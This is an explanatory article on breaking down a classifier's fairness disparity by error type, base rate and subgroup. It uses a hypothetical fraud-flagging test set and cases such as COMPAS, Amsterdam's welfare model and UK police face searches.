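# Finding which groups and which error types drive a classifier's unfairness

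## What a fairness test reports and what it leaves open

A classifier assigns each case to one of two classes. Banks use classifiers to sort loan applications, hospitals to select patients for extra care, and welfare offices to choose which claims to investigate. A fairness test compares a classifier's results across groups of people, such as those defined by sex, age or nationality, and usually reports the size of the disparity as one number. That number can show that the classifier treats the groups unequally. Anyone who wants to repair or defend the classifier then has to break the number down to find which parts of each group and which types of error account for the disparity.

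Such numbers can be hard to get. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to flag risky requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) describes a trial of another model, which selects claims for review while staff make every decision. A month before that article, an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and with what results for each protected characteristic (age, sex, race and other attributes covered by British equality law). The department replied in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) that no model refers claims directly for fraud investigation, but it gave no rates for any group.

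### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

A classifier might flag benefit claims for possible fraud. Each claim is either fraudulent or honest, and either flagged or not, so there are four possible outcomes. A confusion matrix is a table of how many claims fall under each outcome.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Truly positive (fraud)** | True positive: a fraud caught | False negative: a fraud missed |
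| **Truly negative (honest)** | False positive: an honest claimant under suspicion | True negative: an honest claimant left alone |

"Positive" here means the class that the classifier looks for, not a good outcome. "True negatives" can mean two things. In the table it names one cell, but auditors also use it for the whole bottom row, which contains every case that is actually negative. The rates depend on the whole row.

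The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of truly negative cases that the classifier flags. In fraud detection, this is the share of honest claimants it flags. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of truly positive cases that it misses, which here means the share of frauds it doesn't flag. The base rate is the share of the whole group that is truly positive. Many papers report the true positive rate, which is one minus the FNR, so a gap between two groups is the same size in either rate. The denominator of a rate is its effective sample size, which can be far smaller than the group.

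Changing the denominator of an error rate can change which group appears to be treated worse. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, analyzes the confusion matrices of the first version of the city's model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. Among applicants who did not warrant investigation, the model flagged 43.88% of those without Dutch nationality and 25.86% of the Dutch, a gap of 18 percentage points in the false positive rate (FPR). As a share of everyone in each group, the same false positives were 17.68% and 13.70%, a gap of four points. As a share of the people flagged in each group, they were 33.33% and 39.60%, so the Dutch fared worse by this measure. The long dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending, centered on a similar choice of denominator.

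### A test set with two groups

In a hypothetical example, an auditor tests a fraud-flagging classifier on 2,500 claims whose true status is known. Each claimant belongs to group A or group B, and the auditor also has recorded ages for group B.

| Group | Truly negative cases | of which false positives | Truly positive cases | of which false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,600 | 160 | 400 | 80 |
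| B-older | 320 | 32 | 120 | 36 |
| B-younger | 40 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| *B as a whole* | *360* | *48* | *140* | *40* |

For group A, the FPR is 160/1,600, or 10%, and the FNR is 80/400, or 20%. For group B, the FPR is 48/360, or 13.3%, and the FNR is 40/140, or 28.6%. B's rates use the combined counts of its two age groups. Averaging the age groups' rates would give different results because the groups differ so much in size. The base rates are 20% in A (400 of 2,000) and 28% in B (140 of 500).

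Group B thus has the higher rate of both errors, by 3.3 points for false positives and 8.6 points for false negatives.

### Three criteria of equal treatment

Demographic parity requires the classifier to flag the same share of each group, regardless of people's true labels. In the example, it flags 24% of group A (480 of 2,000 people, 160 of them wrongly and 320 correctly) and 29.6% of group B (148 of 500). The rates differ by 5.6 percentage points, so the classifier fails the criterion.

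Whether that failure matters is debatable. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raises two objections to demographic parity. A decision-maker can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, so long as they select the same percentage of each. It also rules out a perfect classifier wherever base rates differ. In the example, a classifier that flagged every fraud and nobody else would flag 20% of A and 28% of B, and this eight-point gap would make it do worse on demographic parity than the flawed classifier under test.

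Their alternative, equalized odds, requires prediction and group membership to be independent given the true outcome. For a two-class decision, this means that honest people must be equally likely to be flagged in every group, and so must fraudulent people. The FPR must therefore be the same across groups, and so must the FNR. A perfect classifier always meets this requirement, but in the classifier from the example, both rates differ between groups.

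Equal opportunity keeps only half of this requirement, and in fraud detection it is easy to keep the wrong half. Hardt and colleagues meant it to apply to the favourable outcome, such as repaying a loan, so that people who would repay have an equal chance of getting one whatever their group. Software applies it to whichever class is labelled 1. In a fraud test that class is fraud, so the software compares how reliably the classifier catches fraudsters in each group. But the people whose opportunities are at stake are the honest claimants, and the relevant comparison for them is the FPR, so it is safer to name the rate being compared than to say only "equal opportunity".

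### From many rates to one figure

An auditor can read off four rates for two groups, but nobody can compare all the rates for thirty groups across hundreds of candidate models. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) gives this as the reason summary figures came into wide use. The formulas it collects include the largest group rate minus the smallest, the ratio of the two, the furthest distance of any group from the average, and the mean distance from the average. The choice of formula changes the result for the same rates. The FNR disparity in the example is 8.6 points as largest minus smallest and 4.3 points as mean distance from the average of the two groups. The paper also shows that such figures tend to overstate disparity when groups are small.

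Equalized odds involves two rates, so a toolkit needs another step to produce a single number. *Common fairness metrics*, from the documentation of the widely used open-source toolkit Fairlearn, describes taking the largest gap between groups in the true positive rate and the largest gap in the false positive rate, then returning the larger of the two. The R package yardstick does the equivalent by default (*Equalized odds*). In the example, the larger gap is 8.6 points.

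Fairlearn's own demonstration shows how much detail a fairness score can leave out. It uses 18 cases in three groups and gives an equalized odds difference of 1.0, the worst possible score. Working through the data by hand shows that this score depends on three cases. The classifier flagged both truly negative cases in one group but did not flag the single truly negative case in another.

The Alan Turing Institute's *Average Odds Difference* defines another summary, the average of the gaps in the FPR and the true positive rate. If the gaps keep their signs, group B's 3.3-point excess in the FPR partly cancels its 8.6-point deficit in the true positive rate, and the average is −2.6 points. The average of their absolute values is 6.0 points. When Fairlearn's developers discussed adding the measure, one of them disliked that a very low FPR could make up for a very high FNR, and said that people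 should generally compute the two separately.

The auditor then compares this single estimate with a threshold and treats anything above it as a problem, which *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) describes as the usual practice. Suppose the tolerance, the largest gap the auditor has decided in advance to accept, is five points. The classifier fails on the equalized odds difference (8.6) and demographic parity (5.6) but passes on the signed average (−2.6). The four-fifths rule, a popular cut-off for ratios, accepts anything between 0.80 and 1.25. Group B's flagging rate is 1.23 times group A's, so the classifier passes on that rule too. Fairlearn's documentation warns that the rule comes from US employment law and has no validity outside it, but government statisticians elsewhere, including the DWP's, have adopted it.

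### Which people, and which mistake

If the auditor settles on 8.6 points, that figure still doesn't show where within group B the errors fall. The FNR for all of B is an average over 140 truly positive cases, and the classifier may miss some kinds of cases far more often than others. Amsterdam, for example, reweighted its training data to remove the disparity between applicants of Western and non-Western nationality, and nearly succeeded on its test data. But full-time parents already had a higher FPR than other applicants, and Lighthouse Reports found that the reweighting had widened that gap, which no figure for nationality could have revealed.

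Nor does the figure identify the mistake, and the two mistakes do different harm to different people. A British case from outside machine learning has both. In 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, matched Child Benefit records against airline data to find claimants who had moved abroad. It suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry. National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) records what followed for eligible families: sudden loss of income, repayment demands, and for some a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions to answer. Residents of Northern Ireland fared especially badly, because the match picked out people who had flown from there and come home through Ireland and over the land border. Of the cases that HMRC investigated in this rollout, the auditors estimated that 38% were ineligible, while 59% were either eligible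 or dropped out after a check of employment records. (These are shares of the flagged cases. An FPR would also need the number of eligible claimants whom the match left alone.)

When the system misses a case, by contrast, the loss falls on public funds and the claimant gains. HMRC had turned to travel data because its older methods did not reliably find claimants who had left the country, so wrong payments could continue for years. It estimated the total loss from fraud and error in Child Benefit at £270 million for 2024–25.

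The two gaps in the example have opposite effects on claimants in B. An honest claimant in B is more likely to be investigated than one in A because B's FPR is higher, while a fraudulent claimant in B is more likely to go undetected because its FNR is also higher. The equalized odds difference reflects only the larger gap, which here is the FNR gap. If an auditor closed the FPR gap completely to protect honest claimants in B, the equalized odds difference would still be 8.6 points.

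Which error deserves more weight depends on what a flag leads to. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, consider a model that refers hospital patients to extra care after discharge. A flag benefits the patient, and a false negative is a patient who needed the care and did not get it. Amsterdam's officials were concerned about what an unwarranted investigation does to a welfare applicant, so they chose to even out false positives as a share of everyone in each group. They rejected another measure, the share of flags that were wrong, because they saw it as measuring the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

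### Working after the fact

Breaking down a disparity in this way is a *post hoc* analysis, so the classifier is already fixed. The analyst does not retrain it or look inside it, and knows only the prediction, true label and group membership for each case. Hardt and colleagues call a test that needs only these facts "oblivious". With two groups, everything such a test can use fits into eight counts. Often no other kind of test is possible, because the workings of many scores are secret. However, Hardt and colleagues also prove that quite different causes can produce identical counts.

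In practice, even the three facts may be incomplete. Data protection law kept Lighthouse Reports from seeing data on individual applicants, so the city ran the analyses itself and shared confusion matrices for eight demographic splits, such as gender, citizenship and parenthood. Those matrices are enough to calculate the rates for women and for non-Dutch applicants, but not for non-Dutch women, an intersectional subgroup (one defined by two or more attributes together), because their matrix can't be calculated from the other two.

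DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) covers only one protected characteristic, age, and no intersections, because too few of the claimants flagged by its advances model had answered the equality questionnaire. It also compares some other traits, including nationality. Non-UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely as UK nationals to have a request referred, and their referrals were about as likely to be correct (a ratio of 0.97). Neither ratio compares FPRs or FNRs. Calculating an FNR requires true labels for cases the classifier did not flag. DWP sends a random sample of low-risk requests to staff, partly to monitor false negatives, but it published no FNR by group.

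The auditor also has to decide which subgroups to examine, and the timing of that decision matters as much as the choice itself. In a planned breakdown, the auditor writes down the subgroups, the rates, the reference group and the tolerance before seeing any results. Herlihy and colleagues assume this setting for what they call disaggregated evaluation, which means measuring a system's performance subgroup by subgroup. In an exploratory breakdown, the auditor uses the results to decide what to check next, trying sex, then region, then type of claim, until some subgroup stands out. Exploration is hard to do without because a plan covers only the subgroups that somebody thought of.

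A subgroup's counts and error rates are the same whether the auditor named it beforehand or found it by searching, but a large gap is weaker evidence when it is the most striking of many. In the diabetes records that Herlihy and colleagues analysed, gender, age and race or ethnicity alone produce 32 subgroups, and according to Fairlearn's documentation, the more finely an auditor divides the data, the more likely it is that some subgroup will fail a test. The age split of group B is a single comparison if the auditor named it beforehand, but if age was the twelfth attribute the auditor tried, a reader needs to know about the other eleven.

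## Splitting a gap into false positives, false negatives and base rates

An auditor cannot add group B's 3.3-point gap in the FPR to its 8.6-point gap in the FNR, because one is a share of honest claimants and the other a share of fraudulent ones. Multiplying each rate by the share of the group it applies to puts both on one scale:

error rate = base rate × FNR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

A group's error rate is the share of its claims that the classifier puts in the wrong class. In group A it is 0.20 × 20% + 0.80 × 10%, or 12% (240 mistakes in 2,000 claims). In group B it is 0.28 × 28.6% + 0.72 × 13.3%, or 17.6% (88 mistakes in 500 claims). The gap is 5.6 percentage points.

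### Three parts of one gap

Missed frauds make up 4% of all claims in A and 8% in B, a difference of 4.0 points. False positives make up 8% and 9.6%, a difference of 1.6 points. By this count, missed frauds seem to account for most of the gap. But B also has proportionally more fraudsters, so missed frauds would make up a larger share of its claims even if the classifier missed the same share of fraudsters in both groups.

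Demographers have the same trouble with death rates, since one town can have a higher rate than another because its people die younger or because more of them are old. Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, published a way to separate the two in 1955. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out its two-part form. The analyst multiplies the gap in each category's rate by the average of the two groups' shares in that category, then multiplies the gap in shares by the average of the two rates. Here the categories are truly positive and truly negative cases, and their rates are the FNR and the FPR. The base rates average 24%, which gives:

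- Missed positives: 0.24 × 8.6 points (the FNR gap) = 2.1 points
- False positives: 0.76 × 3.3 points (the FPR gap) = 2.5 points
- Base rates: 0.08 × (24.3% − 11.7%), the average FNR minus the average FPR = 1.0 point

The parts add up to 5.6, and the false-positive part is now the largest. The base-rate part is positive because this classifier errs more often on fraudsters than on honest people, so a group with more fraudsters gets more errors. If the classifier erred more often on honest people, B's higher base rate would have lowered B's error rate.

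Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that Kitagawa's method needs only rates and shares, not records of individuals. An outsider who has only confusion matrices, as Lighthouse Reports had for Amsterdam, can therefore do the whole calculation. *Understanding Differences in Cancer Survival between Populations* applies the method to survival probabilities and notes that it works whenever a quantity is the product of two others, one of which is usually a composition.

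Splitting a gap also distinguishes gaps of the same size that have different causes. The gap in flagging rates, which decides demographic parity, is also 5.6 points, but the same averaging attributes 5.1 of those points to base rates. McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, proves that under equalized odds the gap in flagging rates equals the base-rate gap times the difference between the true positive rate and the FPR. If B had A's error rates, the gap in flagging rates would be 8 × (0.8 − 0.1), or 5.6 points again. Bringing both of B's error rates down to A's would therefore remove most of the gap in errors but leave the gap in flagging rates unchanged.

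### How the weights change the split

Instead of averaging the base rates, an auditor could calculate how many extra mistakes B's error rates would cause at A's base rate, or how many they cause at B's own base rate.

| Base rate used for the error-type parts | Missed positives | False positives | Base rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's (20%) | 1.7 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| B's (28%) | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Average (24%) | 2.1 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

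Every row adds up to 5.6. With A's base rate, false positives contribute one point more than false negatives, and with B's the two contribute equally. Each row is arithmetically correct, so an advocate for either side could report the one that supports their case.

The disagreement comes from the order in which we change the three quantities, one at a time, to turn A into B. The 8.6-point change in FNR contributes 1.7 points to the gap if the base rate is still 20%, but 2.4 points if the base rate has already risen to 28%. Across the six possible orders, the base-rate part ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 points.

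Measuring every change from A's values doesn't help, because the parts then come to 1.7, 2.7 and 0.8, which leaves 0.4 points unaccounted for. Some analysts report such a remainder as an "interaction". Das Gupta (1993), in *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*, a manual for the US Census Bureau, treats it as a by-product of picking one population as the standard. For example, the US birth rate fell by 3.536 per thousand between 1940 and 1988. With 1940 as the standard, changes in the birth rates of each age and sex account for 2.940 and changes in the population's makeup for 0.620, which add up to slightly more than the fall. With averaged weights, the figures are 2.928 and 0.608, which add up to exactly 3.536.

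Das Gupta quotes Kitagawa as also justifying averaging on the grounds that rates and composition both change during a period and affect each other, so the average over the period is a natural weight. That reason is weaker for two groups of claimants tested at the same time, because one group did not change into the other.

The Shapley value, from game theory, provides a better defense. It divides a team's earnings by giving each player the average amount that player adds across every order in which the players could join. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, explain its use for economic quantities and list four properties that no other rule has together: the parts add up to the total, the order in which the factors are listed makes no difference, a factor that never changes the result gets nothing, and scaling or adding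 outcomes scales or adds the parts in the same way. For the error rate, the Shapley value gives the same answer as Kitagawa's averages. The base rate changes before the FNR in three of the six orders and after it in the other three, so the FNR gap gets the average weight of 24%.

Anyone who wants those four properties must accept 2.1, 2.5 and 1.0, provided they also accept the three factors and the comparison with A, which the theory does not determine. Audoly and colleagues note that the contributions are relative to a reference value, so a different reference would change them. The choice of factors matters more. The same error rate can also be written as the share of people flagged times the share of flags that are wrong, plus the share not flagged times the share of those people who are missed frauds. Averaging over orders with these factors, missed frauds contribute 4.5 of the 5.6 points,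 the higher flagging rate contributes the rest, and wrong flags contribute −0.2, although false positives were the largest part under the original factors.

Both splits are exact. The split using the FPR and FNR suits an auditor who cares about claimants' chances given what they have actually done, while the other would suit a manager asking how well the investigators' time is spent. Neither split identifies a cause. Das Gupta warns that such effects show only how factors are associated with a rate, and that hidden causes may explain them.

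### Reading the signs of the two gaps

Most classifiers score each case and flag the cases above a threshold. Lowering the threshold flags more actual positives and more actual negatives, so the FNR falls and the FPR rises. A group with a higher FPR and a lower FNR than its comparison group therefore looks like a group with a lower threshold or generally higher scores. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a constructed example of this pattern. At a common threshold of 0.50, one group has an FPR of 26.7% and an FNR of 28.2%, and the other has 9.3% and 52.6%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 changes its rates to 26.9% and 26.6%, close to the first group's.

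Adjusting the threshold would not work for group B in the fraud example, where both error rates are higher. Raising B's threshold to bring its FPR down to 10% would let more frauds through, and its FNR is already 8.6 points too high. When both rates are higher, the classifier probably separates honest from fraudulent people less well in that group.

FPR and FNR gaps with opposite signs do not prove that anyone set the thresholds unfairly. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024) repeats an example with professional thieves, who have a 90% chance of reoffending, and amateurs, who have a 10% chance. The first group has 100 professionals and 10 amateurs, and the second has 10 professionals and 100 amateurs. A rule that flags every professional and no amateur treats each kind of thief the same way in both groups, yet the FPR is 53% in the first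 group and 1% in the second, and the FNRs are the reverse.

*Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios* (Camp, 2025) proves a general version. It assumes a common threshold, a score that means the same risk in both groups, and risk distributions in which one group becomes steadily more common relative to the other as the score rises. Under these conditions, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher FPR and the lower FNR. Group B has the higher base rate but also the higher FNR, so unless this is due to sampling error, at least one of the conditions fails, though the result doesn't show which.

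Higher FPR and FNR in group B don't prove that the classifier separates positives from negatives poorly throughout the group. Older claimants in B have the same FPR as A (10%) but a higher FNR (30%, compared with 20% in A). Younger claimants in B have the same FNR as A (20%) but a higher FPR (40%, compared with 10% in A). Each age group does worse than A on only one type of error, but B as a whole does worse on both. Bad labels can also raise both rates. If investigators record the truth less reliably in B, some correct decisions will be counted as false positives and others as false negatives. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, suggest treating a failed test as the start of an investigation, which might find a faulty learning algorithm, a mismatch between the recorded outcome and the one that matters, or a need for better features.

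### Precision and Chouldechova's identity

Someone who acts on flags will want to know the classifier's precision, also called positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who are truly positive. Precision is 66.7% in group A (320 of 480) and 67.6% in group B (100 of 148). A developer could truthfully tell the auditor that a flag is about equally likely to be correct in both groups.

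Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation that connects precision with the error rates, and a few lines of algebra are enough to derive it. In a group of N people, true positives number N × base rate × (1 − FNR) and false positives number N × (1 − base rate) × FPR. False positives divided by true positives also equals (1 − precision) / precision, because the two together make up all the flags. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for the FPR gives:

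FPR = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − FNR)

For group A, the FPR is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 10%, as it should be. If two groups have the same precision and the same FNR, only the base-rate term can differ, so different base rates mean different FPRs. When base rates differ, a classifier therefore can't satisfy both equal precision and equalized odds unless it produces no false positives or no true positives.

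If a developer lowered group B's FNR to 20%, to match A's, and kept B's precision at A's 66.7%, B's FPR would rise from 13.3% to 15.6%, which is worse for honest claimants. If the developer instead brought both of B's error rates down to A's, precision in B would be 75.7%, nine points above A's. In the example with two thresholds, the change that nearly equalized the error rates would cut precision in the second group from 68.5% to about 54%.

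*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes precision gaps and error-rate gaps as drawing on a single "fairness budget". When precision is equal across groups, the equation requires some difference in error rates, but that difference can be in the false positive rate, the false negative rate or both.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument about this began in May 2016. The newsroom ProPublica obtained two years of COMPAS scores, which range from 1 to 10, for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and matched them to criminal records. It counted a defendant as reoffending if a new offense within two years led to a jail booking. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats scores of 5 and above, labeled medium or high risk, as a prediction that the defendant will reoffend.

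| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| of whom flagged | 805 | 349 |
| *FPR* | *44.9%* | *23.5%* |
| Reoffended | 1,901 | 966 |
| of whom not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| *FNR* | *28.0%* | *47.7%* |
| *Precision* | *63.0%* | *59.1%* |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to be flagged with a score of 5 or more, and white defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than Black ones to have a low score. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants. The developer, Northpointe, replied that it was fair because a flag was about equally likely to be right for either race. ProPublica's own tables support Northpointe's claim about how often flags were right, since flagged Black defendants reoffended only slightly more often than flagged white ones.

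Both sides' figures were correct. Chouldechova showed that they came from the same counts, with base rates of 51% and 39%, and that the error rates had to differ at any cut-off where precision was equal. Raising ProPublica's cut-off, which critics had called too low, did not remove the imbalance. When ProPublica counted only high-risk scores as flags, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly flagged.

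The FPR for Black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. By the equation, that ratio is the product of 1.63 from the difference in base rates, 1.38 from the higher true positive rate for Black defendants, and 0.85 from the difference in precision. So base rates account for much of the disparity but not all of it, and the disparity also depends on where the cut-off falls in each group's range of scores.

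COMPAS was wrong about 36.2% of Black defendants and 33.0% of white defendants. This 3.2-point gap in overall error hides two disparities that are each about three times as large and largely offset each other. In the three-part split, false positives contribute 11.7 points, false negatives contribute −9.0, and base rates add the small remainder.

Whether the FPR gap was unfair is a separate question that people still disagree about. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that equal false positive rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for procedural fairness, so ProPublica's comparison is the wrong one. Yeom and Tschantz prove that equal precision, which is Northpointe's test, puts no limit on how far a classifier can exaggerate a real difference between groups. In the fraud example, a classifier could catch 80% of frauds in B and only 8% in A, flagging 33.6% of B and 2.4% of A,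 and still pass that test if two in three flags were correct in each group. I think this is a serious defect in a fairness test used alone, whatever one thinks of the FPR.

The recorded outcomes may also be wrong. Yeom and Tschantz point out that a court wants to know who will commit another crime, but the data show only who was caught. There is evidence that police arrest Black Americans more often than white Americans for the same crime, so some of the "reoffenders" and "non-reoffenders" in the table may be in the wrong row. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica also made a mistake in assembling the data, which inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake changes the precision figures but has little effect on the FPR and FNR, so ProPublica's main comparison still holds.

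To get around the conflict, Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, revised the COMPAS scores so that error rates were equal across races and each score still corresponded to the same risk for both. This doesn't contradict Chouldechova, who notes that a score can be calibrated in that sense and still have unequal precision above a threshold. By the equation, precision must differ when error rates are equal but base rates are not.

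### When one mistake costs more than the other

The error rate counts a missed fraud and a wrongly flagged claimant equally. Few people would weight them equally if they thought about it, and changing the weights can change which error type drives the gap. With averaged base rates, false positives contribute 2.5 points and missed frauds 2.1. If a missed fraud counts for more than 1.23 times as much as a false positive, missed frauds contribute more. If it counts double, they contribute 4.1 points and false positives 2.5.

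Suppose instead that a false positive counts three times as much as a missed fraud. False positives then contribute 7.6 points, missed frauds still contribute 2.1, and the base-rate part falls to −0.9. The base-rate part is negative because false positives now carry so much weight that B's smaller share of honest people reduces its total weighted error.

In the COMPAS data, weighting errors by the harm they do can reverse the overall gap. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. At any ratio above about 1.7, the score's mistakes do more harm per white defendant than per Black defendant. But the harm from a missed reoffender usually falls on a future victim, while the harm from a false alarm falls on the defendant. A single total lets a benefit to one person cancel a harm to another, so the auditor should report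 the weighted parts separately, even when also reporting their sum.

The harm from errors is easier to judge in familiar units. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives flagged defendants a longer penalty and everyone else a shorter one. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average difference in penalty between two groups is the FPR gap times the difference between the longer and shorter penalties. By the same arithmetic, if every flag in the fraud example suspended payments for 30 days, honest claimants would lose an average of three days of payments in A and four in B.

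As with hospital care and welfare investigations, the right weights depend on what a flag leads to, but this doesn't settle who should set them. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and skill with confusion matrices doesn't give an auditor special authority to decide how many honest people may be investigated to catch one more fraud. A benefits agency isn't neutral either, because it loses money to missed frauds while its claimants bear the false positives. People who are accountable to the public for the decision should make it, after hearing from those the mistakes would harm and before seeing which group the weights favor.

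An auditor without such a decision can still report the ratio at which the main driver changes. In the example, this ratio is 1.23 with averaged base rates, 1.56 with A's and 1.0 with B's. Someone who thinks a missed fraud is twice as bad as a false positive will therefore name missed frauds as the main driver with any of these base rates, and someone who thinks a false positive is twice as bad will name false positives.

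## Dividing a gap among subgroups chosen in advance

Group B's two gaps can also be divided by age. The classifier wrongly flagged 32 older claimants and 16 younger ones, which makes B's 48 false positives. Dividing by B's 360 true negatives gives its FPR, so each age group adds its share of the true negatives times its own rate: 320/360 × 10% for older claimants and 40/360 × 40% for younger ones. Because the shares add up to one, subtracting a reference rate from B's total is the same as subtracting it from each subgroup's rate first:

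group's FPR gap = sum over its subgroups of (share of the group's true negatives) × (subgroup FPR − reference FPR)

The FNR version uses shares of the true positives. With A as the reference, the figures in percentage points are:

| Subgroup | FPR gap | Share of B's true negatives | Contribution | FNR gap | Share of B's true positives | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-older | 0 | 88.9% | 0 | 10.0 | 85.7% | 8.6 |
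| B-younger | 30.0 | 11.1% | 3.3 | 0 | 14.3% | 0 |

The whole FPR gap comes from younger claimants and the whole FNR gap from older ones. At A's rates, B would have had 36 false positives and 28 missed frauds, 12 fewer of each than it had.

The sum works only if the subgroups cover the whole group without overlapping. Dividing B into women and younger claimants would count younger women twice and leave out older men. Crossing the attributes avoids this, but the number of subgroups grows quickly with each added attribute. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2,592 subgroups from three yes-or-no attributes, one attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities.

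### Severity and contribution

The severity of a subgroup's gap is its distance from the reference rate, and its contribution is that distance times the subgroup's share. Severity and contribution can rank subgroups differently. B-younger's FPR gap of 30 points is three times as severe as B-older's FNR gap of 10 points. But B-younger's gap adds 3.3 points to B's FPR gap, while B-older's adds 8.6 points to B's FNR gap.

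An honest younger claimant needs the severity to see how the classifier treats people like her, while an official who wants to know which repair would most reduce B's gap needs the contribution.

A subgroup's contribution also depends on people outside it. If B had 3,200 honest older claimants instead of 320, with the same 10% FPR, B-younger's contribution would fall from 3.3 points to 0.4, even though the classifier would still flag four in ten of B's honest younger claimants. A report that lists only contributions will therefore make small subgroups look well treated. If it lists only severity, it can lead an auditor to pursue a problem that affects three people.

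### Gaps that cancel

Contributions can be negative. If the classifier had wrongly flagged 20 older claimants instead of 32, their FPR would be 6.25% and their contribution would be −3.3 points. B's FPR would then equal A's, and a test that compared only A with B would detect no gap, although the FPR for younger claimants would still be 40%.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) give an extreme example in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. A population is half Black and half white, and half of each race are men. A classifier flags every Black man and every white woman, and nobody else. It flags 50% of each sex and 50% of each race, so it passes demographic parity for both attributes. Among men, Black men contribute +25 points to the gap from the overall rate and white men contribute −25, which cancel out. If people's true labels are random, error rates by sex and by race are equal too. Kearns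 and colleagues use the term "fairness gerrymandering" for this pattern, in which a classifier looks fair on each attribute but treats some combinations of attributes very differently. It does not require bad intent, and they report similar violations after applying standard learning methods to real data.

Cancellation is also a reason to report contributions in points rather than as percentages of the gap. If two subgroups contribute +5 and −4 points, the total gap is one point, and the worse-treated subgroup's contribution is 500% of it.

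### What the subgroup is compared with

Comparing each subgroup with A is one option among several. An auditor could also compare it with everyone else in the test set, or with the whole test set including the subgroup itself. The gaps in percentage points are:

| Rate and subgroup | From A | From everyone else | From the whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR, B-older | 0 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| FPR, B-younger | +30.0 | +30.0 | +29.4 |
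| FNR, B-older | +10.0 | +10.0 | +7.8 |
| FNR, B-younger | 0 | −2.3 | −2.2 |

Older claimants in B have the same FPR as A, but they look slightly favored in the other two columns because younger claimants in B raise the comparison rate. The contributions also change when B is compared with the whole test set. B's FPR is 2.72 points above the overall rate, and younger claimants contribute 3.27 points to that gap while older ones contribute −0.54.

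Comparing a subgroup with the whole population also understates the gaps of large groups, because a large group mostly determines the average. A subgroup's gap from the whole population equals its gap from everyone else multiplied by one minus its share. Group A has 82% of the true negatives, so its 3.3-point advantage over B shrinks to 0.6 points when A is compared with the whole population.

The auditor might prefer to compare younger claimants in B with younger claimants in A. If the classifier flagged honest younger claimants at 40% in both groups, the problem would be its treatment of younger claimants, and B's gap would partly reflect how many of them each group contains. The test set has no ages for A, so the auditor can't make this comparison, but can still use the sum to see where in B the extra errors fall.

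### Face searches in the police database

UK police use a face recognition program made by Cognitec to search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), forces run about 25,000 searches a month, and trained staff check every possible match. Britain's national measurement institute tested the program with photographs of 401 volunteers and a reference set of about 180,000 images, and published the results in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). A false positive here is a search for somebody who is not in the reference set that still returns a candidate above a chosen similarity score. With that threshold at 0.8, the false positive rates were:

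| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 3.0% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Black | 9.9% | 0.4% | 5.5% |
| White | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.04% |
| All | 3.8% | 1.5% | 2.7% |

An auditor who looked only at ethnicity would see a high rate for Black people and miss that the rate for Black men was close to the rate for white people. The volunteers included 60 Black women and 51 Black men. When the two groups are weighted by those numbers, Black women contribute about 5.3 points of the 5.5-point gap between Black and white subjects, and Black men contribute about 0.2.

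Comparing subjects by sex alone would be misleading in the same way. Women's rate was 2.3 points higher than men's, but Black women account for more than the entire gap. When each group of women is compared with all men, Black women contribute about 2.5 points to the gap, Asian women 0.4 and white women −0.6. Among Asian subjects, men had the higher rate, though the difference was not statistically significant.

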